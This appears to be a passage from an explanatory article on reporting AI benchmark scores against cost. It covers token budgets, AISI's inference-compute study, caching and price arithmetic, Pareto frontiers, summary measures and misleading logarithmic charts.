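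However, the price per token differs between models, so using the same number of tokens doesn't mean spending the same amount. AI News reports that GPT-5.5 costs exactly twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, but that it uses fewer tokens, which brings the effective increase down to roughly 20%. That implies about 40% fewer tokens for the same work. A plot against tokens therefore shows GPT-5.5 scoring higher with fewer tokens, while a plot against dollars shows customers paying about 20% more for a gain of 0.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Brown works for OpenAI, whose models look good when the axis shows tokens. His case for a curve is still strong, but it doesn't settle what the curve should measure.

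### The AI Security Institute's experiment

The best evidence on how much single scores miss comes from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), which covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Its core experiments tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks of software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The other two are security benchmarks, for which the paper uses earlier AISI data from a partly different set of models.

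Every model made five runs per task, with token limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults. The harness used compaction when a run grew too long. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended early if the model kept repeating the same one. Each model attempted the five core benchmarks both with and without feedback. With feedback, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and the run stopped once one was; otherwise, the harness reported only that it had saved the answer.

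The researchers then calculated the score at every budget t:

score(t) = credit earned by all runs within t tokens / number of runs

On most benchmarks, a run earns one point if any of its answers is correct, and it keeps that point, so a curve of these scores can never fall.

The table below shows how much the scores improved beyond each benchmark's usual budget, averaged over the six models. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain starts from the top of the range. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the average gain for both conditions divided by log₁₀(tested budget / usual budget).

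| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
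| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The paper's abstract lists Terminal-Bench among the benchmarks where larger budgets substantially improve performance, but the discussion groups it with those where the gains are much smaller. Both descriptions are defensible because they start from different budgets. Going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens raises the budget by only about a third, so a gain of 1.3 points is quite a lot. The usual range starts at 932,000 tokens, and a tester who stops there misses far more. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

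Terminal-Bench scores rise more per tenfold increase in tokens than Humanity's Last Exam scores do, though an estimate from such a short stretch of the curve is rough. McFadyen and colleagues also found that all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. However, their test for a plateau is very strict, requiring a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 86 tasks and five runs each, two successes during that doubling are enough for a model to count as still improving. Agreement among all six models is therefore better evidence of continued improvement than any one curve.

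There is no comparable gain for the security benchmarks, but their curves also kept rising. On a set of 71 short security tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

Extra submissions raised scores even where a larger budget did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 14.4 points to the first-answer score, mostly within the usual budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Dividing the same total budget among ten independent attempts raised the score on that exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. These figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Two testers who use the same number of tokens can therefore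 get very different scores, so a cost plot needs a note on retries, just as a table does.

Newer models solved more tasks on every benchmark in this analysis, often including harder ones, and usually did so more reliably. Tests with a small token budget miss some of that improvement. AISI also estimates how long a security task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of success falls below 80%. For one recent model, this length was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in this task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. This supports Brown, since scores at a low fixed budget would have made AI progress look slower than it was.

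The FrontierMath result is the weakest in the study. It uses only 12 tasks, so each is worth 8.3 points, and the reported average gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points amounts to about one and a half tasks. The researchers also warn that newer models may have seen some of the problems in training. A language model graded the answers on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. All the models used the same simple harness, and a better one might make a flat curve rise.

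Counting any correct answer is also generous, because without feedback neither the model nor a customer would know which answer to keep. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Finally, AISI varied the budget while keeping effort high, whereas launch charts such as Anthropic's compare effort levels. A model may gain nothing from a larger budget at high effort and still do much better at high effort than at low, so a customer can't use a plateau in AISI's curves to choose an effort level.

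### What speaks for a single number

On HealthBench, all six models' scores plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. Their curves would be nearly flat across most of the plot, so one score per model would give the reader the same information.

Curves can also be expensive. At Anthropic's price for Opus 5, $5 per million tokens read, a run of 30 million tokens would cost about $150 before any discount for repeated text. Five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost $75,000 for one model on one benchmark, although many runs end before the limit. Cost is a weaker objection to a budget curve than to an effort curve. Once a tester has paid for the long runs, they can calculate the score at every smaller budget from the logs, as in AISI's formula. An effort curve needs new runs at each level.

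More measurements also bring more chances for error. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its launch page for Claude Sonnet 5 because a cost chart for BrowseComp used a simpler method than the company's standard one.

Buyers may not want a curve, and a score and a price at a sensible setting may be enough for them. ARC Prize insists on two axes, but it ended up with three short recommendations: o3 for the highest accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Flash for a balance of accuracy and cost, and a low-effort Grok model as a modest upgrade from models that don't reason. Kapoor and colleagues likewise separate buyers' needs from researchers'.

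### A rule for when a curve is needed

One number is enough for comparing two models if the difference in spending is too small to explain the difference in score. A reader can estimate how many points the extra spending could have bought:

points from extra spending = slope × log₁₀(cost of the dearer run / cost of the cheaper run)

The slope is the gain per tenfold increase in cost. If the lead is much larger than the result, the single scores give the right order. If the lead is similar or smaller, the comparison needs a curve.

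Cursor's *Spend less and ship more with your models* contains a good test case from the coding tool company's own benchmark. At max effort, Fable 5 scores 70.5% at $17.32 per task and Opus 5 scores 70.0% at $8.23. At the next level down, Fable 5 scores 68.4% at $11.73, so spending about 48% more gained it 2.1 points, a slope of roughly 12 points per tenfold increase in cost. Fable 5's max run cost 2.1 times as much as Opus 5's, which at that slope would explain a lead of about 4 points (12 × log₁₀(2.1)). Its lead is only half a point, so a table that ranks it first would be misleading. The lower-effort result confirms this, because at $11.73 Fable 5 already scores below the cheaper Opus 5 run. On HealthBench, by contrast, the slope is about 0.1 points per tenfold increase, so even a hundredfold difference in cost would explain only 0.2 points.

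Readers also need a curve if they will use a different effort level from the tester, unless the scores at the two levels are close. They need one as well if they want to know the most a model can do and its score was still rising at the end of the test. A lab that publishes only one score can let readers estimate the slope by adding what that score cost and the score at half the budget.

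## Computing the cost axis

The cost axis can show tokens, time or dollars, and the choice can change which model looks better. GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same work but cost more money. All three numbers can also change while the model stays the same, so readers need to know how the tester calculated them.

### Tokens, time and dollars

Token counts don't depend on prices or server load, so they are useful for comparing one model's effort levels. They work less well for comparing models from different labs, because each lab has its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. The same page might be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,300 for another.

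A lab can also change its tokenizer between two models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic warned that the same input could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as with Opus 4.6. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted the tokens in identical inputs for both models. A long set of instructions rose from 5,039 tokens to 7,335, a factor of 1.46, which is above Anthropic's range. A 30-page PDF rose by a factor of 1.08.

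A larger measurement comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to models from many labs. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville looked at over a million requests from customers who had switched from Opus 4.6 to 4.7, and compared Anthropic's token counts with an estimate that assumes about four characters per token. For the same amount of text, Opus 4.7's counts were 32% to 45% higher than Opus 4.6's. On a plot of score against tokens, Opus 4.7 would therefore look less efficient even if both read and wrote exactly the same words.

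A tester can recount every model's text with the same tokenizer. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* describes doing this with an OpenAI tokenizer to measure writing speed. For its Intelligence Index, however, the company uses the counts each lab reports, so its token totals for different labs are probably in slightly different units. Recounting also requires the full text, but labs often show only a summary of a model's reasoning.

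Many token axes count only output tokens, which were about 3% of the total when Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra on the index at max effort.

Time matters most to someone waiting for an answer, but it is the hardest of the three to reproduce. Artificial Analysis has published two different times for that same test of Astra, 22.2 minutes per task at 39 tokens a second and 19.2 minutes at 45. The score, token count and cost were identical, and the change in speed accounts for the whole difference. Speed varies partly because identical requests can run on different machines. OpenAI's *How GPT-5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) explains that the company routes requests by geography, available capacity and type of chip.

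Time figures also depend on which minutes the tester counts. Artificial Analysis (2026) defines time per task as the time the model spends generating text, which leaves out the wait while a program compiles or a test suite runs. If four agents work in parallel for ten minutes, the user waits ten minutes but pays for forty minutes of work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the launch report for Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna, reports the lead agent's time but the whole team's tokens and cost. This represents both the wait and the expense fairly, as long as readers look at both the time and cost charts.

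OpenAI estimated the times and costs in that report by simulation, and warns that real results may vary substantially. The times assume fast processing, but the costs assume the regular price. Fast processing costs twice as much, so a customer who wants the charted speed should expect to pay about double the charted cost. For the security benchmark ExploitGym, OpenAI ran the models on a faster internal system and then rescaled the times to public speeds, so some estimated times exceed the test's two- and six-hour limits even though the models obeyed them during the run.

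Dollars are usually the best unit for comparing labs. They put input tokens, output tokens and tool use on one scale, and they don't require a common tokenizer, because the bill already includes any extra tokens a tokenizer produces. But dollar figures depend on a price list, which a lab can change at any time.

### The cost of one task

Labs charge different prices for four kinds of token, so the cost of a task is

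cost = (F × p_F + H × p_H + W × p_W + O × p_O) / 1,000,000 + tool fees

F is the number of fresh input tokens, H the number of input tokens read from a cache, W the number written to the cache, and O the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens. Each p is the price per million tokens of that kind. The cost per task is the average cost over all tasks. For an index of several benchmarks, Artificial Analysis also weights each benchmark's cost by that benchmark's share of the index.

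The harness resends the growing record at every step, so without a cache the lab's computers would process the same instructions and files dozens of times. The cache stores the result of processing the beginning of the record, and the lab reuses that result as long as the beginning stays exactly the same. This is why OpenAI's own harness only adds new material at the end.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* lists Claude Fable 5's prices per million tokens as $10 for fresh input, $12.50 for writing to a five-minute cache, $1.00 for reading from it and $50 for output. Writing text to the cache costs 25% more than sending it as fresh input, but each reuse saves 90%, so caching saves money after a single reuse. Fable 5.1 has the same prices except for cache reads, which cost $0.25.

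In an invented repair task, the harness sends the model 41 requests. The first contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. Each response adds 1,000 tokens and each tool result adds another 1,000, so every request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. The last request is 100,000 tokens long, and all 41 together contain 2.46 million input tokens. With caching, 100,000 of those tokens are cache writes and the other 2.36 million are cache reads. The model outputs 41,000 tokens, and renting a machine to run the code costs $0.10.

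| Item | Fable 5, no caching | Fable 5, caching | Fable 5.1, caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $24.60 | $0 | $0 |
| Cache writes | $0 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Cache reads | $0 | $2.36 | $0.59 |
| Output | $2.05 | $2.05 | $2.05 |
| Machine | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | $26.75 | $5.76 | $3.99 |

Caching cuts the bill by 78% for the same model and the same work. Fable 5.1's cheaper cache reads save another 31%. A cost plot that used cached prices for one lab and uncached prices for another would not give a valid comparison for a task like this.

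Caching saves more on long tasks than on a one-question quiz, which has almost no input to reuse. If the harness sent 81 requests instead of 41, the input would rise from 2.46 million tokens to 8.1 million, because the later requests are the longest. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) reports in its cost calculations for a physics benchmark that giving models tools greatly increases both total and cached input.

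Testers can easily count the same tokens twice. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of models that read legal documents, subtracts cached tokens from the input total reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra before applying the full price. The reported output total already includes reasoning tokens, so adding them separately would count them twice.

The cached share can also differ between a test and ordinary use. A tester who runs hundreds of similar tasks in a row may reuse more text than a customer would, and a customer's cache may expire if their tools take longer than five minutes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines the tokens from the test with current measurements of how often each model's cache works. This makes the result more typical of real use, but the published cost isn't what Artificial Analysis paid for the run.

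### Why the price per token misleads

Fable 5.1 looked like a cheaper version of Fable 5, with one price cut by 75% and the others unchanged. Anthropic promised "a substantial reduction in the overall cost of running the model", according to 9to5Mac, and savings of up to about 45% on work with many steps. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task at max effort:

| Model at max effort | Score on the Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
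|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 62 | $3.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 66 | $3.76 |
| Fable 5.1 at the old cache-read price | 66 | about $5.16 |

Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5, and the extra output cost more than the cheaper cache reads saved. Cache reads cost $0.75 less per million tokens and saved about $1.40 per task, which implies roughly 1.9 million cached tokens per task.

In the invented task, if Fable 5.1 writes 1,700 tokens per response instead of 1,000 and the harness keeps all of them in the record, the output costs $3.49 instead of $2.05. The longer record also raises the cost of cache writes and reads, so the total rises from $3.99 to $5.91, slightly more than Fable 5's $5.76.

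Anthropic and Artificial Analysis could both be right, because Anthropic's statement seems to be about what the price cut saves, while Artificial Analysis compared the two models on the same tasks. If cache reads make up 60% of a bill, a 75% cut in their price lowers the bill by 45%, provided the number of tokens stays the same. On the Intelligence Index, the cut lowered Fable 5.1's bill by about 27%. The cost increase also depends on the effort level. At xhigh, Fable 5.1 scored 65 for $2.72 per task, which was a higher score than Fable 5 got at max, at a lower cost. A customer switching to Fable 5.1 could therefore save money by turning the effort down one level.

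Price per token can also be a poor guide to the cost of the work when comparing models from different labs. *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a test in which models matched recordings to printed text. With batch discounts, Opus 5 cost $12.50 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $15. Opus 5 still cost 21% more per unit of work at its cheapest setting and 80% more at high effort, because it wrote 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The test covered only two units of material, and the testers had developed the prompt with GPT-5.6, so it is weak evidence of which model is cheaper in general.

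How two models compare on cost can differ between benchmarks. At launch, GPT-6 Astra's prices were 2.5 times Sol's, so with the same mix of tokens it had to use 60% fewer tokens to cost the same. It roughly did so on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, where Willison quotes the company as finding that the two models cost about the same at max effort. On the Intelligence Index, Astra also used fewer tokens than Sol, but not few enough to offset its higher prices, according to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*.

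Opus 4.7's new tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text. The price per token hadn't changed, so Willison expected the model to be around 40% more expensive. Summerville found that customers' bills for the same amount of text rose by only 12% to 27%, except for short prompts, where they fell slightly because the model gave much shorter answers. Summerville's explanation is that the cache absorbed most of the extra tokens. But if the number of every kind of token rises by a third, the bill rises by a third whatever share of them is cached, so something else must have changed too, such as the share of input that comes from the cache. That share probably did rise, since 93% of the extra tokens in prompts of over 128,000 tokens were cached. Customers may have been using the cache better, in which case the 12% to 27% understates the new tokenizer's effect on their bills.

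### When the price changes

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $30 to $20 per million output tokens. Cache read and write prices fell by 20% along with the input price. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* calls the new prices promotional and guarantees them only until November 21. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms the cut and the dates.

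At launch in July, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) put Sol at $1.04 per task at max effort, with about 15,000 output tokens. At $30 per million tokens, output accounts for $0.45 of that, and various kinds of input account for the other $0.59. Cutting the output cost by a third and the input cost by a fifth gives about $0.77. Sol's point on a cost plot would therefore move 26% to the left, although the model has not become more efficient.

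The change was much larger for Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. On July 9, OpenAI reported that Luna beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam at about a sixteenth of the cost. On July 30, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) put Luna's cost on the same benchmark at nearly 99% below Fable 5's. OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% between the two reports, which lowered its cost from about a sixteenth of Fable 5's to about 1.25%. Both claims were accurate when published, but a reader who saw only the second might think Luna had become five times as efficient in three weeks.

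A launch report uses prices from a particular day, while Artificial Analysis uses current list prices. Fixed prices let readers check the original claim, and current ones are more useful to a buyer. A point copied from an old chart into a new one may not be comparable with the others. A model's measured cost can also change when its prices don't. Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 at $3.25 per task in June and $3.14 in September, perhaps because it had revised the index slightly or its cache measurements had changed.

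A lab can protect readers from these problems by publishing the token counts behind each point, separately for each of the four kinds of token. Anyone can then recalculate the cost when prices change.

### What the dollar figure leaves out

Most published costs assume that the customer pays list price for every token, but many people have a subscription instead. Outlook Business reports that subscription prices stayed the same when OpenAI cut Sol's price for developers. A cost plot in dollars doesn't show how many tasks fit into a monthly allowance, which is the useful figure for a subscriber.

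Businesses may pay much less than list price, or more. *GPT-5.6 Sol is now 50% off a lower price* (Zheng, 2026) lists the prices at Vercel, which resells access to models. On August 21, a million input tokens for Sol cost $1 with Vercel's half-price discount on the slow Flex tier, and $8 at OpenAI's list price for fast processing. When a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output, so a few very long tasks can raise the average cost considerably.

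Failed attempts cost money too. A benchmark's cost per task normally includes the tasks the model got wrong, but a customer wants to know the cost of a success. If the customer can recognise a failure and simply tries again, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

Cost per success is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $5 per success. One that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time costs $4 per success, so it is cheaper to use even though each attempt costs more. The formula underestimates the cost for tasks that a model can never solve, because no number of attempts will help.

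Some attempts fail because of a server error. Artificial Analysis retries these up to 30 times, and testers who retry must decide whether to count the tokens used in the failed attempts. Cost records can also be incomplete. In one test of a Gemini model, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* had cost data for 359 of 360 attempts and reported the sum as a known subtotal, without estimating the missing amount. One missing record hardly matters there, but if the longest runs lacked records, the average would be too low.

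Checking an answer often costs more than producing it. If an expert who earns $120 an hour spends 15 minutes on each answer, the check costs $30, and the $0.62 difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 hardly matters. A model whose mistakes are easier to find could be cheaper overall, even at several times the price.

Finally, a model's price can differ from what the lab spends to run it. OpenAI reported on July 29 that better software had reduced the cost of running its models by 20%, yet the next day it left Sol's standard price unchanged. It cut that price three weeks later, at a time of growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese companies. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy used to run language models, found that output prices in April 2026 differed by a factor of about 3 to 30 between Chinese and US companies. It lists infrastructure, subsidies, quality, speed and exchange rates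 among the possible reasons but does not separate their effects. A cost plot in dollars is therefore poor evidence of how much computing a model needs, or of whether the lab can keep the price that low.

### What the caption has to state

Without a caption, a reader can't tell which of these choices the tester made. The caption on the cost chart in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* is better than most. It lists the token types counted, including cache reads, cache writes and reasoning, and explains the weighting, but it doesn't date the prices or mention failed attempts.

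A caption needs to state the unit, the date of the prices, how the tester handled caching, the harness, and whether failures count. For the invented repair task, it could read:

> The cost axis shows the average cost per task in US dollars, at September 1, 2026 list prices for standard speed. It includes cache reads and writes as measured in the test, reasoning tokens and machine rental. We ran one agent in version 1.2 of our in-house harness, with at most 100 requests per task. The average includes failed tasks but excludes attempts that ended in a server error. Token counts are in the appendix.

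If the axis shows tokens, labs should name the tokenizer in the caption and state whether the count includes input tokens. If it shows time, readers need to know the processing speed, the measurement date and whether the time includes waiting for tools. If the cost or time is simulated, the axis label should include the word "estimated", because a note at the bottom of a long launch report is easy to miss.

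## Drawing and reading a cost plot

A tester who has a score and a cost for each setting can easily draw the plot. Here are invented results for two new models at three effort levels. At each level, both models cost the same, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Cost per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40% | 30% |
| $2 | 50% | 46% |
| $8 | 54% | 62% |

The tester plots cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Each cost is four times the one before, so the marks are evenly spaced along it. Model A's line rises by 10 points and then by 4. Model B's line starts lower and is straight because it rises by 16 points each time. A leads by 10 points at $0.50 and by 4 at $2, and B leads by 8 at $8.

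The lines cross somewhere between $2 and $8. If u is the fraction of the distance from $2 to $8 along the axis, then

A's score = 50 + 4u

B's score = 46 + 16u

The two are equal when u is 1/3, at a cost of 2 × 4^(1/3), or about $3.17 per task. But nobody tested either model at $3.17. If the tester redraws the plot with a linear dollar axis and joins the same points with straight lines, the lines cross at $4. The data show only that B overtakes A somewhere between $2 and $8, and there may be no effort level between those costs for a customer to choose.

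### The cost-efficiency frontier

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) calls a model dominated if another model scores at least as high at no greater cost, and is better on at least one of the two. A buyer can ignore dominated models. The points for the remaining models make up the cost-efficiency frontier, or Pareto frontier.

In the example, A dominates B at $0.50 and $2, and B dominates A at $8, which leaves A's 40% at $0.50, A's 50% at $2 and B's 62% at $8. The frontier drawn from these results alone is a staircase that starts at A's 40%, stays flat until $2, steps up to 50%, stays flat until $8 and steps up to 62%. Someone with $5 to spend per task can therefore get 50%, the same as someone with $2.

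Many charts instead join the frontier points with sloping lines, which suggests that $5 buys a higher score than A's. A customer can achieve this by sending half the tasks to A at $2 and half to B at $8, for an average cost of $5 and an expected score of 56%. A straight line on the logarithmic plot passes through about 58% at $5, slightly above the mixture's expected score.

A model can drop off the frontier without getting worse if a newer model scores higher and costs less. In November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis (2026) found slightly more capable on its index than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task. Neon therefore dominates Carbon on that index.

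A model can also be on the frontier by only a small margin. On Cursor's coding benchmark, Fable 5 at max effort is there only because it scores half a point more than Opus 5, at over twice the cost. Few customers would pay that much for half a point, and the difference may be noise.

The frontier on a chart includes only the models that the chart's maker tested. When Gundlach and colleagues drew one for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond as of November 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made up much of the cheap and middle part, while closed models made up most of the expensive end. A lab that leaves open-weight models off its chart may therefore show its own models on parts of the frontier where open-weight models perform better for the price.

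### Several numbers from one curve

Curves are awkward to quote, so people reduce them to single numbers. METR's July 2026 note on measuring AI agents describes more than half a dozen ways to do so, and generally avoids recommending one over another. Applied to the invented data, they give different winners:

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at $2 | 50% | 46% | A |
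| Score at $8 | 54% | 62% | B |
| Cost of reaching 50% | $2 | about $2.83 | A |
| Cost of reaching 54% | $8 | about $4 | B |
| Plateau score | about 54% | not reached, at least 62% | B |
| Lowest cost per success | $1.25 | $1.67 | A |
| Adjusted score, if a solved task is worth $20 | 40% | 36% | A |
| Adjusted score, if a solved task is worth $100 | 48% | 54% | B |

Most score tables are meant to report scores at a fixed cost. This assumes that readers have about the same budget as the tester, or that the curves have flattened enough that budget hardly matters. Neither is true of B, whose score is still rising at $8.

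Comparing costs at a fixed score works only if both models can reach that score. For a target of 60%, B needs about $6.73, while A never reaches it in the test. The measure works best when a new model does the same things as an old one for, say, a third of the price, because the saving is then the same whatever the target. METR doubts that this is typical, citing evidence that new models also reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost.

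The plateau score depends on how flat a curve has to be before the tester calls it a plateau. A gained 10 points from the first fourfold increase in cost and 4 from the next, so it is probably levelling off, though it may gain a few more points at higher cost. B has not reached a plateau yet, so reporting 62% as its limit would be wrong.

Cost divided by success rate is the cost per success from the previous section, which METR credits to Erol and colleagues. It assumes that failures are easy to spot and retry, and it strongly favours cheap models. A third model that cost $0.05 per task and solved 5% of them would cost $1 per success and beat both A and B, though it would be useless to anyone who needs most of the tasks done. The ranking also depends on which effort level the tester picks, since at their top settings A costs $14.81 per success and B $12.90.

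The expenditure-adjusted score needs one more piece of information, the value of a solved task. If value rises in proportion to the score, then

adjusted score = score − cost per task / value of a solved task

For each model, the tester takes the highest result across all settings. This result is the score a free model would need to be equally useful. With these numbers, neither model is worth using if a solved task is worth less than $1.25. A at $0.50 is best when a solved task is worth between $1.25 and $15, A at $2 is best between $15 and $50, and B at $8 is best above $50.

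This is the most useful measure for a buyer, but a lab can't calculate it for everyone, because a solved task might be worth $5 to one customer and $5,000 to another. Value also may not be proportional to the score. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, since a customer who can trust every answer no longer has to check each one.

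METR also describes measures that compare a model with people, such as the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which the model still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Suppose people score 0% for $0.50, 30% for $2 and 60% for $8. They overtake A at about $5.81 but are still behind B at $8, so B has the longer horizon. Very few launch charts include a curve for people, though, and measuring one means paying people to attempt the tasks at several budgets.

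### How fast the cost of a given score falls

Cost at a fixed score is the usual way to measure how quickly AI gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied Epoch AI's token counts by the lowest prices that Artificial Analysis had listed at the time, and kept the models that no earlier model had dominated. They then fitted

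log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each point is harder to gain. The coefficient c measures how cost changes over time at a given score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME mathematics contests | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
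| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The evidence is good for the mathematics problems and science questions, but for software repair it is too thin to rule out that the cost stayed flat or rose. The rate also depends on the score. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell about 31-fold a year for the group with the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. With all models included, not just those on the frontier, the overall fall was 3.8-fold. A claim that AI gets ten times cheaper every year is therefore incomplete without a benchmark and a score.

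Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On a cost plot, the old part of the frontier moves left while its top end extends to the right. A lab that looks only at the top end can mistake higher spending for technical progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, the scores of frontier models on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast. At their estimated rates, a group of models that scores 50% would reach about 79% a year later if spending grew, but about 66% at the same cost.

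### Why a logarithmic axis flatters

On a chart of computing progress, a straight line usually means exponential growth, because the vertical axis is logarithmic. Cost plots normally have the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis instead, so a straight line means that the cost has to grow exponentially to keep the score rising at a constant rate. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), and complains that many people got excited about OpenAI's o1 and o3 models because they misread such charts.

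Model B's cost per task quadruples with each 16-point gain, although its straight line looks like steady progress. The first 16 points cost an extra $1.50 per task, or about 9 cents a point, and the next 16 cost $6, or about 38 cents a point. If the line continued, a score of 78% would cost $32 per task and 94% would cost $128. On an ordinary dollar axis, the line would curve, making the rising cost per point easy to see.

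Ord applied the argument to o3's results on ARC-AGI-1. The high-compute version scored 88%, compared with 32% for the best o1 result, but it used more than 1,000 times as much computing power as the low-compute version of o1. It cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person could do the same task for $3. OpenAI had never published results for the two models at the same cost, so readers couldn't compare them fairly from the chart. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. Ord thought o3 was probably better at equal cost, but considered the public data weak evidence.

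Ord assumed that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold fall would take five years and o3's score would become affordable around 2030. That rate now looks too slow. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate for GPQA Diamond, the same fall would take about four years, and at their rate for AIME, less than three. Their prices also reflect competition between providers, which Ord's estimate left out, but customers benefit from that too.

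Ord also regards moving a curve to the left as modest progress, because it lowers costs by a constant factor, and would be more impressed by a steeper curve or a higher plateau. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to solve harder problems, but a tenfold saving is substantial for a company with a large AI bill.

Logarithmic axes are still worth keeping. Earlier ARC-AGI-1 results ranged from $0.037 to $200 per task, and a linear axis would squash every affordable model against the left edge. Labelling the axis clearly in dollars is a better remedy than a ban, because readers can then work out what each extra point costs. Ord also asks, just as reasonably, that a lab wanting to show progress over its old model test both models over overlapping cost ranges.

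### What else a plot can leave out

The number of settings a lab tests for each model can determine which model looks better. Suppose Model B's developer tests B at all three levels but tests Model A only at $8. B then dominates A's single point, so B's three points make up the entire frontier. Readers would conclude that B is better at every budget, although A is better at two of the three. A single point for a rival model doesn't show how that model would do at lower effort.

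Cropping the cost axis can have the same effect. A plot that starts at $4 leaves out the cheap settings where A does best, so B is ahead or level everywhere on it. Cropping the score axis makes every line look steeper and every gap look larger, as it does with bars.

Some charts also shade a region to guide the reader. The chart on Artificial Analysis' *Todos os lançamentos*, the Portuguese version of its list of releases, marks both a "Pareto line" and a "most attractive quadrant". The line is more useful. A quadrant covering everything cheaper than $3 and better than 45%, for example, would include both models' $2 points, even though A's dominates B's, and would exclude B's $8 point, the best choice for anyone with valuable tasks.

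Each dot shows the average cost per task, but individual tasks can differ enormously in cost. If 90 tasks cost $1 each and 10 cost $71 each, the average is $8. A customer with ordinary tasks would pay far less than the average, and one with hard tasks would pay nearly nine times as much. It would help if labs also published the median cost and the cost of the most expensive tenth of tasks.

Finally, a lab chooses which benchmarks get a cost plot. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has one for the coding benchmark DeepSWE, but reports only a single score for Opus 5 on each of four versions of SWE-bench. Anthropic isn't simply plotting the benchmarks it wins, since Opus 5 trails GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE by 68.8% to 72.7%. A model that is cheap for its score on one benchmark may be expensive on another, so the missing curves may not look like the published ones.

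### Anthropic's charts for Opus 5

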